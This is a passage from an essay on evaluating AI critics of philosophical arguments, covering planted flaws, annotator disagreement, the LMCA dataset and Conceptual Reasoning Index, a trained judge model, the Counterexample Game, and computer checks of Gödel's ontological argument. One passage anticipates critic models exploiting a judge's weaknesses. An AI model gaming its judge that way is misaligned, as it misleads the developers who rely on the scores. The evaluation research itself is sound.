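Another way to help readers see the intended flaw is to make it more obvious. Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), a competition for fallacy detectors, provides two versions of each argument. In one example, someone on Reddit concludes that Hondas are overrated because a friend's car died early and his own needed repairs. The enhanced version adds that two cars are all the proof anyone needs and that every Honda ever made is the same. Readers will agree more easily about the enhanced version, but few people argue like that. Boudry and colleagues described the same choice between clear and realistic fallacies.

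In *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026), a model rewrites each planted fallacy until a second model recognizes the intended type. The second model had earlier agreed with a panel of five experts more than 95% of the time. The rewriting should remove most of the failed attempts, but it also removes any fallacy too subtle for the second model to recognize, and these may be the best tests of a critic.

Readers may disagree about an edit's effect even when they know which feature it was meant to change. *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation* (2026) altered the context of arguments to change one feature at a time. Two students saw both versions, with the differences highlighted and the intended feature named. They judged whether that feature had increased, decreased or stayed the same, or whether the question was irrelevant. They gave the same answer 75% of the time, with a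 kappa of 0.57.

Researchers who plant flaws should therefore measure both how often annotators agree with each other and how often each annotator gives the label the researchers expected. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports both measures for three annotators of legal documents in which researchers had planted citations that did not support the text. Only the second measure can reveal a failed plant, because annotators could all agree that a planted flaw isn't there.

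### What to do when annotators disagree

Researchers who have measured disagreement still need to decide how to score a critic. Suppose five philosophers read the altered free will argument without the two sentences that rule out further premises. Three say the conclusion does not follow. The other two think the author has obviously assumed determinism, and see no flaw. The table shows how four common methods would score a critic that is certain there is a gap and another that is certain there is none.

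| Method | Critic that reports a gap | Critic that reports no flaw | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Right | Wrong | The critic sides with the larger group |
| Several accepted labels | Right | Right | The critic gives answers that some expert would defend |
| Graded label (60% "gap") | Off by 40 points | Off by 60 points | The critic predicts how experts divide |
| Discarding disputed items | No score | No score | The critic does well where experts agree |

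A majority vote gives every item a single answer and helps to cancel out individual slips, but it can also raise a critic's score when the critic hasn't changed. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares language models' labels with those of three human coders. The models generally agreed more closely with the coders' majority vote than with the coders individually, although the texts and the models' answers were the same. Discarding the outvoted coder's label is fine if that coder wasn't paying attention. But the two philosophers who defend the free will argument have a reason for their view, and taking a majority vote would discard it as if it were a slip.

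Accepting several labels for a passage preserves the minority view. Helwe and colleagues did this for 65 passages, and "no fallacy" could be one of the accepted labels. People matched these sets of labels better than they matched any one person's labels, which Helwe and colleagues took as a sign of quality. But a set that accepts more answers is also easier to match. If the set for the free will argument accepts both "gap" and "no flaw", the argument tests only whether the critic invents some other objection.

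One of their examples, "We know God exists because he made everything," is close to philosophy. They label it circular reasoning. A theist might reply that the speaker is summarizing an argument that the world must have had a maker, which may be a bad argument but need not be circular. If researchers also accepted that reading, they would have to decide how charitably to interpret speakers.

Huang and colleagues add labels based on agreement between models. They exclude models whose labels were unusual, then add a label if at least half of the remaining models chose it and their explanations passed the formal check. To be cautious, they do this only for the quarter of statements with the least disagreement. The most disputed statements, which are most likely to have several reasonable readings, therefore get no new labels.

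A stricter approach keeps each expert's labels separate. In *FadeIT at EVALITA 2026* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2026), a competition based on the Italian posts, the organizers scored each system against both experts and averaged the results. The best system scored 56.39 out of 100 at naming the fallacies in a post. A system that gives only one set of answers cannot score 100, because it cannot match both experts when they differ. Its score should therefore be compared with how well the experts match each other.

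*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes hard labels, which record one answer per item, from soft labels, which record how the answers were distributed. A soft label for the free will argument would be 60% "gap" and 40% "no flaw". Soft labels preserve the most information, but *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that scores based on them measure whether a system matches the human distribution, not whether it makes good decisions. A critic could learn that philosophers usually split three to two over arguments about free will without understanding why either side judges this one as it does.

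Discarding disputed items, as Recchia and colleagues did, makes the remaining labels more reliable, but a good score then doesn't show how well a critic handles disputed cases. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) describes a better option, which is to keep all the items but score the agreed and disputed ones separately. Readers can then see whether the critic does well only on the easy cases.

Researchers can also ask the annotators why they disagreed. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic online comments, annotators looked at each other's answers and sorted the differences into errors, compatible answers and different interpretations. They had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. In most of the remaining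 disagreements, the annotators accepted that the other interpretation was reasonable.

The five philosophers could do the same. If the two who saw no flaw agreed that the conclusion does not follow from the stated premises alone, all five could accept that as the label. If the two insisted that any fair reader would supply determinism as a premise, the researcher would know she had found a real disagreement about how to read the argument, which another vote would not resolve.

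## Expert ratings of critiques of philosophical positions

Two philosophers may disagree about whether the altered free will argument has a gap, yet agree that "you have assumed determinism without arguing for it" is a better objection than "determinism is a depressing theory". Researchers can use this kind of agreement, instead of certifying flaws, by collecting objections to a position and having experts rate how much each one weakens it.

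Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and three co-authors built a dataset of expert-rated critiques, which they later named LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). They describe it in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, a paper dated September 2025 and published in July 2026. Each entry contains a position, a critique of it and at least one expert's ratings of the critique, but no record of a flaw.

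### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

The researchers call a question conceptual if nobody has realistic access to the right answer and no widely accepted method would settle it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Whether we have free will is a typical example. They mainly argue that on such questions it is easier to judge an argument than a conclusion, especially when the argument comes with its context.

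For example, Alice proposes utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. Bob could object that in some trolley cases an act seems wrong even though it has the best results. Or he could object that if the universe contains infinite well-being, the theory gives no reason to help one more person, since doing so would not increase the total. If Alice has addressed neither problem, both objections are sensible, and the trolley objection is more central. If she says she is only concerned with finite cases, the infinity objection hardly matters. A utilitarian can agree with these assessments of the two objections.

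The evidence offered for the thesis in general is informal. Philosophers have settled few large debates, but both sides often consider the same arguments important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments.

Ratings also avoid a contradiction that flaw labels can create. A researcher who labeled both compatibilism and its denial false would contradict herself, but she can give a high rating to a critique of each, because the two critiques can be equally strong.

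### Collecting the critiques

The 2025 version has 951 rated critiques of 442 positions. The researchers adapted 168 positions from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and forums. Others came from philosophy coursework, existing datasets and language models, and the researchers wrote some themselves. The topics include ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety.

Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. To find difficult ones, the researchers generated many critiques, had their best AI judges rate them, and picked some on which the judges disagreed. They also added some that the judges rated highly, whether or not the judges were right.

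Raters could not see who had written a critique, although they could often tell when the author was a language model. They took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short position and critique. When two raters differed widely, they discussed why, and either could add a revised rating if the other pointed out something they had missed. The dataset keeps the original ratings too.

### The seven scores

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 in seven ways.

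| Score | Question for the rater |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true? |
| Clarity | Can a reader who makes an effort work out exactly what the critique means? |
| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing to the criticism? |
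| Single issue | Does the critique keep to one objection? |
| Overall | How good is the critique, all things considered? |

Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. Suppose an essay claims that catching octopuses is probably wrong. Its author thinks there is a 50% chance that octopuses feel pain and, independently, a 50% chance that catching them ruins the reef, and that either would make it wrong. The chance that catching them is wrong is then 75%. If octopuses certainly felt no pain, the chance would fall by a third, to 50%, so a critique of the claim about pain has a centrality of 1/3.

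Now suppose the critique only halves the chance that octopuses feel pain. Its strength is 1/2, and the product is 1/6. The chance that catching octopuses is wrong falls from 75% to 62.5%, which is one sixth lower.

The researchers score AI judges only on this product of centrality and strength, because it is often unclear how to divide the credit between the two. Suppose someone objects that approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like, fails an extremely important criterion. Approval voting does fail it, but the criterion is unimportant. One rater may take the critique to be attacking the claim that approval voting meets every important criterion. That claim is central, but the critique does not refute it, so she gives a centrality of 1 and a strength of 0. Another may take the critique to be attacking the claim that approval voting meets this particular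 criterion. The critique refutes that claim, but the position does not depend on it, so he gives a centrality of 0 and a strength of 1. Both raters think the critique does no damage, and both products are 0.

The overall score starts from the product. Raters then adjust it for insight, clarity, errors and padding.

To judge a critique's strength, an LMCA rater imagines someone who found the position convincing and had not yet thought of any objections, and asks how far the critique should lower that person's confidence. Van Inwagen's test also uses an imagined audience, but it consists of neutral agnostics who either change their minds or don't.

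Several rules in the rubric deal with disputed premises. An appeal to authority adds nothing to a critique's strength, so a critic can't refute dualism by reporting that most philosophers reject it. Merely expressing disagreement earns a low score. So does calling a premise unjustified without saying why, unless the premise is obviously suspect. So a critic that attacks Singer's strong principle has to give a reason to doubt it.

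Under the rubric, raters also read a position fairly literally, but if it has several plausible readings, they give extra weight to the one on which the critique does worst. In the altered free will argument, a critic might object that line 3 needs the condition "if determinism is true". A rater who finds it plausible that the author took determinism for granted would lower the critique's score, but other raters would not. Raters who follow the same policy can therefore still disagree, because they have to decide which readings are plausible.

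### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral duty from purely descriptive premises, which many philosophers think is impossible:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

Two critiques grant that the argument is valid but deny that its premises are both descriptive. One says line 1 is not descriptive because it contains the word "ought". But line 1 only reports a belief. It would still be true if Aunt Dahlia were mistaken, so someone can accept it without accepting that Bertie has any duty.

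The other writer blames line 2 because it implies a claim about what people ought to do. If everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do.

Three raters gave overall scores of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05 to the critique of line 1, and 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00 to the critique of line 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the critique of line 1 a 0.9, reasoning that line 1 covertly introduces a moral claim through the content of the belief. The researchers describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought.

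Both critiques reach the same verdict on the argument, so scoring critics only on whether they reject it would give both equal credit. The ratings distinguish the right diagnosis from the wrong one. A planted flaw could also do this if whoever planted it recorded that line 2 is flawed and why.

A defender of the argument could reply that line 2 describes how reliable one woman's beliefs are, just as "everything in this encyclopedia is true" describes a book. The raters evidently did not find this reply convincing, but a philosopher who did would score the critique of line 2 lower.

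### How closely the raters agreed

To compare two sets of ratings, the researchers calculate a loss, which is 0 when the ratings are identical. With Δ for the difference between two scores, it is:

loss = 0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.2 |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 |Δ clarity| + 0.1 |Δ correctness| + 0.05 |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 |Δ single issue|

If the human rater gives a critique less than 0.5 for clarity, only clarity and the overall score count, half each.

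Opus 4's and Cooper's ratings of the critique of line 1 differed by 0.9 on the overall score, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness, and matched on the rest. The loss is therefore 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73, which is very large.

The researchers tested their own agreement on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all 52, a fifth rated the first 43 and a sixth rated the first 23. They first rated the critiques without seeing each other's scores. They then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and also in writing. They were supposed to change a rating only because of a point about the critique, not just because the others disagreed.

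The table shows how far ratings were from the group's average final rating. The ranges run from the closest rater to the furthest.

| Ratings | All 52 critiques | The 23 that all six people rated |
|---|---|---|
| People, before discussion | 0.081–0.127 | 0.064–0.149 |
| People, after discussion | 0.058–0.069 | 0.044–0.065 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 | 0.153 |

Across all 52 critiques, every rater was closer to the final average than GPT-5 was, even before discussion. But the comparison favours the raters, because their final ratings are part of the average and GPT-5's are not. On the smaller set, one rater's first ratings were about as far from the average as GPT-5's, though this result is very uncertain with so few critiques.

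A fairer comparison uses a larger set of critiques, including those that two people rated outside this exercise. On 209 critiques, Oesterheld's ratings had a loss of 0.139 against Cooper's first ratings, while GPT-5's had a loss of 0.208. Two other raters had losses of 0.151 and 0.159 on the critiques that Cooper had also rated, and GPT-5 again did worse.

Rechecking, as well as discussion, brought the ratings closer together. Before the meetings, Cooper rechecked most of her ratings, with the best AI judges' ratings available for comparison. Her loss against the eventual group average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the second look, and little from the AI ratings. Many of her initial differences from the group were therefore probably slips, which a researcher could reduce by having each expert rate everything twice.

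### Disagreements that remained

Most of the large differences arose because raters read the position or critique differently, or expected different amounts of detail in a refutation. Discussion usually brought their ratings within 0.3 of each other. In one case, they largely agreed on the strength of a critique despite opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. This is encouraging given Tobia's finding that theists were more likely to call an argument for God valid than an argument against, but it is a single case.

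Three disagreements stayed large. In one, the raters read a text differently and continued to find each other's readings implausible.

Another critique targets the position that poverty does not make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. It describes two people without legs, one born that way and one whose legs the government removed right after birth. Both face the same limits for almost their whole lives, so it seems odd to say that only the second is unfree to walk. The raters differed over how compelling this example is, and their overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78. As in the case of the woman with a device in her brain, the strength of the critique depends on whether one shares the intuition, so more discussion may not help.

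The third was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique objects that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Raters disagreed about whether someone proposing this would already have considered the objection, in which case it adds little. Their overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

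Some other disagreements in the dataset were about how much philosophy the reader should already know. One position is that choosing an embryo because it will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. A critic replies that an act is wrong only if it makes someone worse off, and that the chosen child is not worse off because it would otherwise never have existed. The reply looks strong because many people find this view of wrongness attractive at first, but the view also has implications that many find hard to accept. Raters sometimes disagreed about how much those implications should lower the score.

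Some critiques by language models began with a correct point, but the rest showed that the model had not understood it. Raters disagreed about how much credit the opening deserved.

Raters who judge arguments instead of conclusions must still take a view on a contentious claim, such as that God exists, when an argument rests entirely on it and the critique simply denies it. The raters found that this caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation did, but they acknowledge that other raters might have found otherwise.

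### A small group of raters

Six people produced all the ratings in the 2025 version. Four of them wrote the paper with one other researcher, and the other two are named in its acknowledgments. Cooper rated 946 critiques, and the next most active rater, Oesterheld, rated 211. A model's score on the whole dataset therefore mostly measures how well it agrees with Cooper.

Having one main rater makes the ratings consistent, and comparisons with the other five people show that her ratings are not unusual within the group. But people who work together may share assumptions. In the PhilPapers Survey, decision theorists were half as likely as other philosophers to favour taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. A different group of specialists might disagree with this one about critiques in decision theory, and long discussions within the group would not reveal that disagreement. Researchers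 could check by asking a few philosophers who hold opposing views and have never met the team to rate the same 52 critiques.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

By August 2026 the LMCA dataset had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings, and Cooper had still rated all but 16 of the critiques herself. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combined the dataset with other tests to measure how well AI systems handle conceptual questions. LMCA counts for 60% of the index, and tests of consistency and of decision theory count for 20% each. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, produced the work in collaboration with Anthropic.

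According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, the LMCA score is now 100 times the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings. Random ratings would score about 0. The correlation replaced the loss described above.

Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score about 85, because the human ratings it must match are noisy. They expect an ideal system to score 100, or very nearly, on the other two parts, so the ceiling for the whole index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91. As of 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6 (plus or minus 2.1). Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the researchers expected models to start approaching the LMCA ceiling in about a year.

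Correlation with the experts' ratings does not measure how generous a judge is. If a model rated every critique 0.2 higher than the experts did, its correlation with them would still be perfect. This is reasonable if the aim is to rank critiques, but if a critic earns credit for every objection rated above some fixed level, a generous judge would reward many bad objections.

The ceiling also holds only if the errors in the human ratings are random. If Cooper consistently undervalued some kind of objection, a model that learned to do the same would score higher.

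The index also doesn't measure how well a model writes critiques, because it only includes ratings of existing ones. To test new critiques, Cooper and colleagues have one model write a critique and a second model rate it after seeing the rubric and the expert ratings of other critiques of the same position. They report that the second model's ratings are fairly accurate, and hope to add this test to the index.

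### Training a judge on the ratings

The expert ratings can also serve as training data. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, from August 2026, describes an experiment with Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model. The researchers asked it for a single digit from 0 to 9 with no written reasoning. They calculated its rating by averaging the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. Training then moved the probabilities toward digits close to the expert's rating, so the experts only had to supply ratings and not example reasoning for each one.

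The researchers measured how well the model ranked critiques of the same position. If the model puts two critiques in the same order as the expert, the error is 0. If it reverses them, the error is the difference between the expert's ratings. By Cooper's ratings, reversing the two Aunt Dahlia critiques would give an error of 1, and reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 would give an error of only 0.02. In the 2025 paper, random ratings had an average error of 0.173.

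The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five different ways. Training reduced the error on the test critiques in all five splits. It closed about half of the gap between the original Qwen model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, and the trained model often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Most of the improvement came from recognizing bad critiques. In one of the test sets, experts had rated 100 critiques at 0.1 or below.

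| Author of the weak critique | Number | Original model's average rating | Original model: rated 0.9 or more | Trained model: rated 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The original model gave nearly a third of the weak model-written critiques almost full marks. Their fluent, confident style may have raised the scores. But part of the difference between the two rows may exist because the researchers deliberately included in LMCA some model-written critiques that AI judges overrated.

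The trained model ordered the critiques better. A judge that only lowered all its ratings would also reach 0% in the last column, but the order of the critiques would not change.

A more serious worry is that the model learned to recognize who wrote a critique. In LMCA, model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, and the researchers' own long critiques are almost always strong, so a judge could do fairly well by recognizing the researchers' style. To test this, the experimenters reworded the critiques. The trained model kept its advantage over the original model, and its ratings hardly changed.

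The researchers also translated the critiques into Mandarin. On the translations, the trained model did worse than the original model in two of the five test sets, apparently in part because training had stopped too early. In a follow-up on one test set, they trained for twelve passes through the data instead of three. The error on English critiques fell from 0.111 before training to 0.076 after three passes and 0.053 after twelve. On the Mandarin translations, it fell from 0.098 to 0.084 and then 0.055.

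These tests show that the model does not depend on particular wording. But as the researchers acknowledge, other superficial features can survive a rewrite. For example, a vague critique stays vague when rephrased, and a long list of objections stays long. A harder test would use many pairs like the Aunt Dahlia critiques, which are about equally short and confident and reach the same verdict but locate the flaw in different lines, so a judge could not tell the critiques apart by style.

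The researchers see the judge as a step toward training models to write better arguments, and they expect those models to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A critic trained this way would produce objections unlike any in LMCA, so the judge could do well on existing critiques and still misrate the new ones.

### The Counterexample Game

Drucker and Mahowald asked for a simpler judgment than the LMCA researchers did. Someone proposes a definition, such as "a game is an activity done for fun". A language model proposes a counterexample, another copy of the model revises the definition to handle it, and the process repeats. Raters decide whether each counterexample shows that the definition is too broad or too narrow. A counterexample fails if the definition already handles the case correctly or if the case is too confusing to assess.

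The two researchers and three graduate students in philosophy each judged 60 counterexamples by Claude Opus 4.5. On average they accepted 32%. Opus 4.5, acting as a judge, accepted 60%. In 96 of the 108 disagreements between a person and the model, the model accepted a counterexample that the person rejected. Opus 4.5 may have accepted more because it was judging its own counterexamples.

Some cases were easy. Everyone accepted a stressed professional poker player as a counterexample to the definition of a game, since he is playing one without having any fun. They also all rejected a rural family whose nearest neighbour is two miles away as a counterexample to the idea that neighbours live close to each other, since two miles may count as close in the countryside.

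A harder case was children's make-believe with no fixed rules, which the model offered as a counterexample to a later definition of a game. Four of the five people denied that it is a game. Opus 4.5 accepted the counterexample, arguing in part that developmental psychologists and game theorists call such play a game. Under the LMCA rubric, this appeal to authority would not have made the objection any stronger.

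The human raters also disagreed with each other. Kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 across the ten pairs of raters. The pairs agreed on 57% to 78% of the counterexamples, but two people who each accepted 32% at random would agree on about 56%. Opus 4.5 had a kappa of 0.42 with the humans' majority vote, higher than any pair of humans had with each other. This doesn't show that it judged better than they did, since a majority vote is easier to match than one person's verdicts.

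The critic in the game must always find another objection, and its later objections succeeded less often. By the model's own generous standard, 69% of its first counterexamples worked, but only 17% to 30% did after the definition had been repaired five or more times. In longer games that mixed models from three companies, definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average. Opus 4.5 rated them slightly more accurate after the first two repairs, but no more accurate with further repairs. Many of the later repairs presumably answered objections that had not identified a real problem.

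### Why agreement looks higher for LMCA

Cooper and colleagues describe their raters' agreement with each other as high compared with agreement between people and models. Drucker and Mahowald describe their raters' agreement as only fair to moderate. Part of the contrast comes from the measures. Unlike kappa, the LMCA loss does not correct for chance. Most LMCA critiques are weak, with an average overall score a little above 0.3, so two people who gave nearly everything a low score would have a small loss even if they never agreed on which critiques were good. A yes-or-no verdict also exaggerates small differences. If one rater is 45% convinced by a counterexample and another is 55% convinced, they give opposite verdicts, but their scores on the LMCA scale would differ by only 0.1.

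Correlations allow a rough comparison. Drucker and Mahowald also asked people to rate the importance of each counterexample from 1 to 5, and the correlation between pairs of people ranged from 0.23 to 0.52. For LMCA, the estimated ceiling of 0.85 is the correlation between an ideal judge and the human ratings. If two raters' errors were independent and equally large, that ceiling would imply a correlation of about 0.85² = 0.72 between them. The LMCA raters therefore still seem to have agreed more closely, so the choice of measure probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

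The material also differs. Correlations tend to be higher when items vary widely in quality, and LMCA contains both worthless critiques and careful refutations. All 60 counterexamples came from one model playing one kind of game. Many of them also depend on whether an everyday word applies to an unusual case, so raters have little to rely on except intuition. The LMCA raters also found it hard to agree on intuitions, as the example of the two people without legs shows, but most of the critiques they rated give reasons that they could examine step by step.

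Finally, the LMCA raters had a long rubric and had discussed many earlier disagreements, which probably affected how they rated new critiques. Similar discussions might have helped with some of the counterexamples. One definition held that to accuse someone is to say that they did something wrong, and the counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three people accepted the counterexample, and a fourth thought the definition already covered the case. The fifth noticed that the definition could mean either saying that someone did something that is in fact wrong, or saying both that they did it and that it was wrong. The mother does the first, if leaving milk out is wrong, but she does not explicitly do the second. If the five had talked, they might have agreed on a verdict for each reading. It is less clear that talking would have settled whether make-believe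 is a game.

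## Flaws that can be checked without settling the premises

The LMCA raters had to judge how far each critique weakened a position. Some defects don't require that judgment, because a computer can check for them whatever anyone thinks of the premises. The best-documented case in philosophy is the logician Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God. Philosophers still disagree about its axioms, but a computer has proved that his 1970 version is inconsistent.

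### Gödel's ontological argument

An ontological argument is an attempt to prove from the concept of God alone that God exists. Gödel worked on his for many years and in 1970 showed notes on it to the logician Dana Scott, who later presented a slightly different version in a seminar. In *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, Benzmüller and Scott (2025) go through a 1970 manuscript found among Gödel's papers.

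The argument's one undefined term is "positive". Roughly, positive properties are those that a perfect being should have. In plain words, Gödel assumes:

1. If two properties are positive, so is the property of having both. A footnote extends this to any number of properties.
2. Of any property and its opposite, exactly one is positive.
3. A positive property is necessarily positive.
4. If a positive property necessarily implies another property, that one is positive too.
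5. Necessary existence is positive.

He also gives three definitions:

- A being is God-like if it has every positive property.
- An essence of a thing is a property that necessarily implies every property the thing has.
- A thing has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there must be something with that essence.

Assumption 2 implies that a God-like being has only positive properties, since otherwise it would have some property and its opposite. Those properties are necessarily positive, so anything God-like must have them all, which makes being God-like an essence of the being. Necessary existence is also positive, so the being has it. Therefore, if a God-like being exists, one necessarily exists. In the usual logic of possibility and necessity, it follows that if a God-like being is possible, one necessarily exists.

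Gödel needs the footnote to assumption 1 to show that a God-like being is possible. Being God-like combines all the positive properties, so it is positive itself. And a positive property must be one that something could have. If nothing could have it, then trivially whatever has it also has every other property, including its opposite. By assumption 4, its opposite would then be positive too, which assumption 2 forbids.

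### The contradiction in the 1970 version

In 2013 Leo-II, a program that searches for proofs, derived a contradiction from Gödel's assumptions. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo write in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that nobody had noticed the contradiction since the manuscript appeared in the early 1970s. They needed a long time to understand the program's proof and rebuild it in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step.

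The contradiction comes from properties that nothing could have, such as not being identical to oneself. Call this one the empty property.

1. The empty property trivially implies every property, so by Gödel's definition it is an essence of everything.
2. A thing with necessary existence would therefore need something to have the empty property. Nothing can, so nothing can have necessary existence.
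3. Necessary existence is then also a property that nothing could have, and it too implies every property.
4. Necessary existence is positive, so every property it implies is positive, including pairs of opposites.
5. But only one of two opposites is positive.

In 1995 the philosopher Robert Adams had come close to finding the inconsistency. Benzmüller and Scott quote his remark that a property necessarily false of everything would be an essence of everything, and that one could draw undesirable conclusions from this. He did not say that the axioms were inconsistent.

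Scott's version adds a few words to the definition of essence, requiring a thing to have any property that is its essence. Nothing has the empty property, so it is no longer an essence of anything, and step 1 fails. Scott added the words because they seemed natural, without knowing about the contradiction. Gödel had included them in some earlier notes, and it is unknown whether he left them out on purpose in 1970.

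To show that the repaired assumptions are consistent, Benzmüller and Scott used Nitpick, a program that searches for models. It found a possible world with a single individual, who is God-like, in which all the assumptions are true. Contradictory assumptions have no model, so finding one proves that these assumptions are consistent.

The premises of Gödel's 1970 ontological argument can never all be true. The argument is therefore valid, since its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, but it can never be sound. A theist who believes the conclusion and an atheist who finds talk of positive properties meaningless can both accept this verdict. Anyone who doubts it can rerun the derivation in the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory GoedelVariantHOML1*, as they could rerun a failing test in code.

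### Modal collapse

The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel proved that Scott's version implies modal collapse, the claim that every truth is a necessary truth. Many philosophers find this consequence almost as bad.

Suppose it is raining in Vienna. The God-like being then has the property of existing while it rains in Vienna. Being God-like is an essence of that being, so it necessarily implies every property that being has, including this one. Since a God-like being necessarily exists, it is necessarily raining in Vienna. The same reasoning makes every truth a necessary truth.

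*Modal Collapse in Gödel's Ontological Proof* (Kovač, 2012) explains that modal collapse seems to deny freedom and imply determinism, which is why philosophers have proposed so many repairs. *Computer-supported Analysis of Positive Properties, Ultrafilters and Modal Collapse* (Benzmüller and Fuenmayor, 2019) confirmed by computer that two of the best-known variants of the proof, by C. Anthony Anderson and Melvin Fitting, avoid it.

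Kovač thinks Gödel wanted modal collapse. In his notes, Gödel wrote that the necessity of a thing's properties should follow from the existence of God, and he called arguing in the other direction the "bad way". He also wrote that the positive sentences and the true ones are the same. Kovač quotes Francesco Orilia's observation that a theologian who already believes every truth is necessary could welcome Sobel's proof as confirmation. In *On the Maximality of Positive Properties and Modal Collapse*, Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller (2026) go further and argue that the variants without collapse give up the absolutely infinite God Gödel had in mind.

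Computers can help to locate the source of the collapse. Piergiorgio Odifreddi and Thiago Gomes had claimed that the collapse is unavoidable once the positive properties form a structure called an ultrafilter, with God as its generator. The properties form an ultrafilter roughly when they satisfy assumptions 1, 2 and 4 within each possible world. Benzmüller (2026), in *Demodalising Gödel's God?*, refutes the claim with a model of two possible worlds and one individual, who exists in both. In each world, the positive properties are the ones this individual has there, so the individual is God-like. A sentence that is true in one world and false in the other is not necessary where it is true, so there is no collapse.

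Assumption 3 fails in this model because the property of existing while the sentence is true is positive in only one of the worlds. Benzmüller proved that if the positive properties form an ultrafilter in every world, assumption 3 and modal collapse are equivalent. This does not show that assumption 3 is the mistake, because someone who accepts the collapse has no reason to give up the assumption, and someone who rejects the collapse could instead deny that "existing while it rains in Vienna" is a genuine property. Kovač once proposed a restriction of that kind.

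A tamperer who gave a critic Scott's version could therefore record as a fact that the axioms imply modal collapse, but not that this is a flaw. She could turn it into one by adding a sentence to an essay that defends the axioms:

> God might not have created the world.

The essay now contradicts itself, since its axioms imply that whatever happened had to happen. Both sides in the debate about modal collapse can accept this label. The contradiction is much harder to spot than two conflicting sentences about distance and famine relief, because the critic has to derive one of the conflicting claims from the axioms.

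### Which assumption has to go

An inconsistency shows that at least one assumption is wrong, but not which one. Scott's change to the definition of essence blocks the contradiction. Benzmüller and Scott found that one can also block it by keeping Gödel's definition and changing what "necessarily implies" means, so that a property that nothing could have no longer implies every other property. One could also deny that necessary existence is positive, or that for every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.

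As with the essay that contradicted itself about distance, the record should describe the conflict without blaming one side. It should list the assumptions the derivation uses, and any critique that shows they conflict should be accepted. This is a lower standard than requiring critics to say what to repair, but which repair is best is partly a philosophical question. For example, the alternative repair permits a strange model in which the empty property is positive and nothing is God-like, unless the extended version of assumption 1 is used. Such side effects are reasons to prefer one repair, but they don't prove that the other is mistaken.

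### When the programs find nothing

The footnote to assumption 1 shows a different risk. Without the footnote, the provers failed to derive that a God-like being is possible, and Nitpick found no counterexample. Odifreddi and Gomes reported this as an unsuccessful attempt to continue the proof. Benzmüller has since shown that this possibility does not follow from the assumptions without the footnote.

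The individuals in his countermodel are the natural numbers, and the positive properties include being greater than 1, being greater than 2, and so on. For any finite set of these properties, some number has all of them, but no number is greater than every number, so nothing in the model has all the positive properties. Nitpick searches only finite models, and no finite countermodel exists, so it could not have found one.

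A failed search therefore doesn't show whether a step is valid. But a tamperer who has the countermodel could plant an inferential flaw by deleting the footnote and stating that assumption 1 covers only finite combinations. Philosophers could then confirm the gap without deciding whether any property is positive.

### Whether the formal version is the argument

A critic of this approach may say that the computer checked formulas and not Gödel's argument. This worry is partly technical. Isabelle does not work directly in the logic of possibility and necessity, so Benzmüller and Scott translated that logic into a more expressive one, which has terms that name particular possible worlds. Gödel's language has no such terms, so a proof that uses them might establish something about the translation that does not hold in the original logic.

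In *Proofs Without Nominals*, Benzmüller (2026) therefore audited all 427 results in the earlier study. His detector certified the existing proofs of 313. The proofs of the other 114 contained terms that it did not certify, though none of these terms named a world, and he replaced each of those proofs with a certified one. In a companion paper, *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, Benzmüller (2026) moved the whole study to a second proof assistant. A comparison program found all 548 pairs of statements identical, and he proved every named result again.

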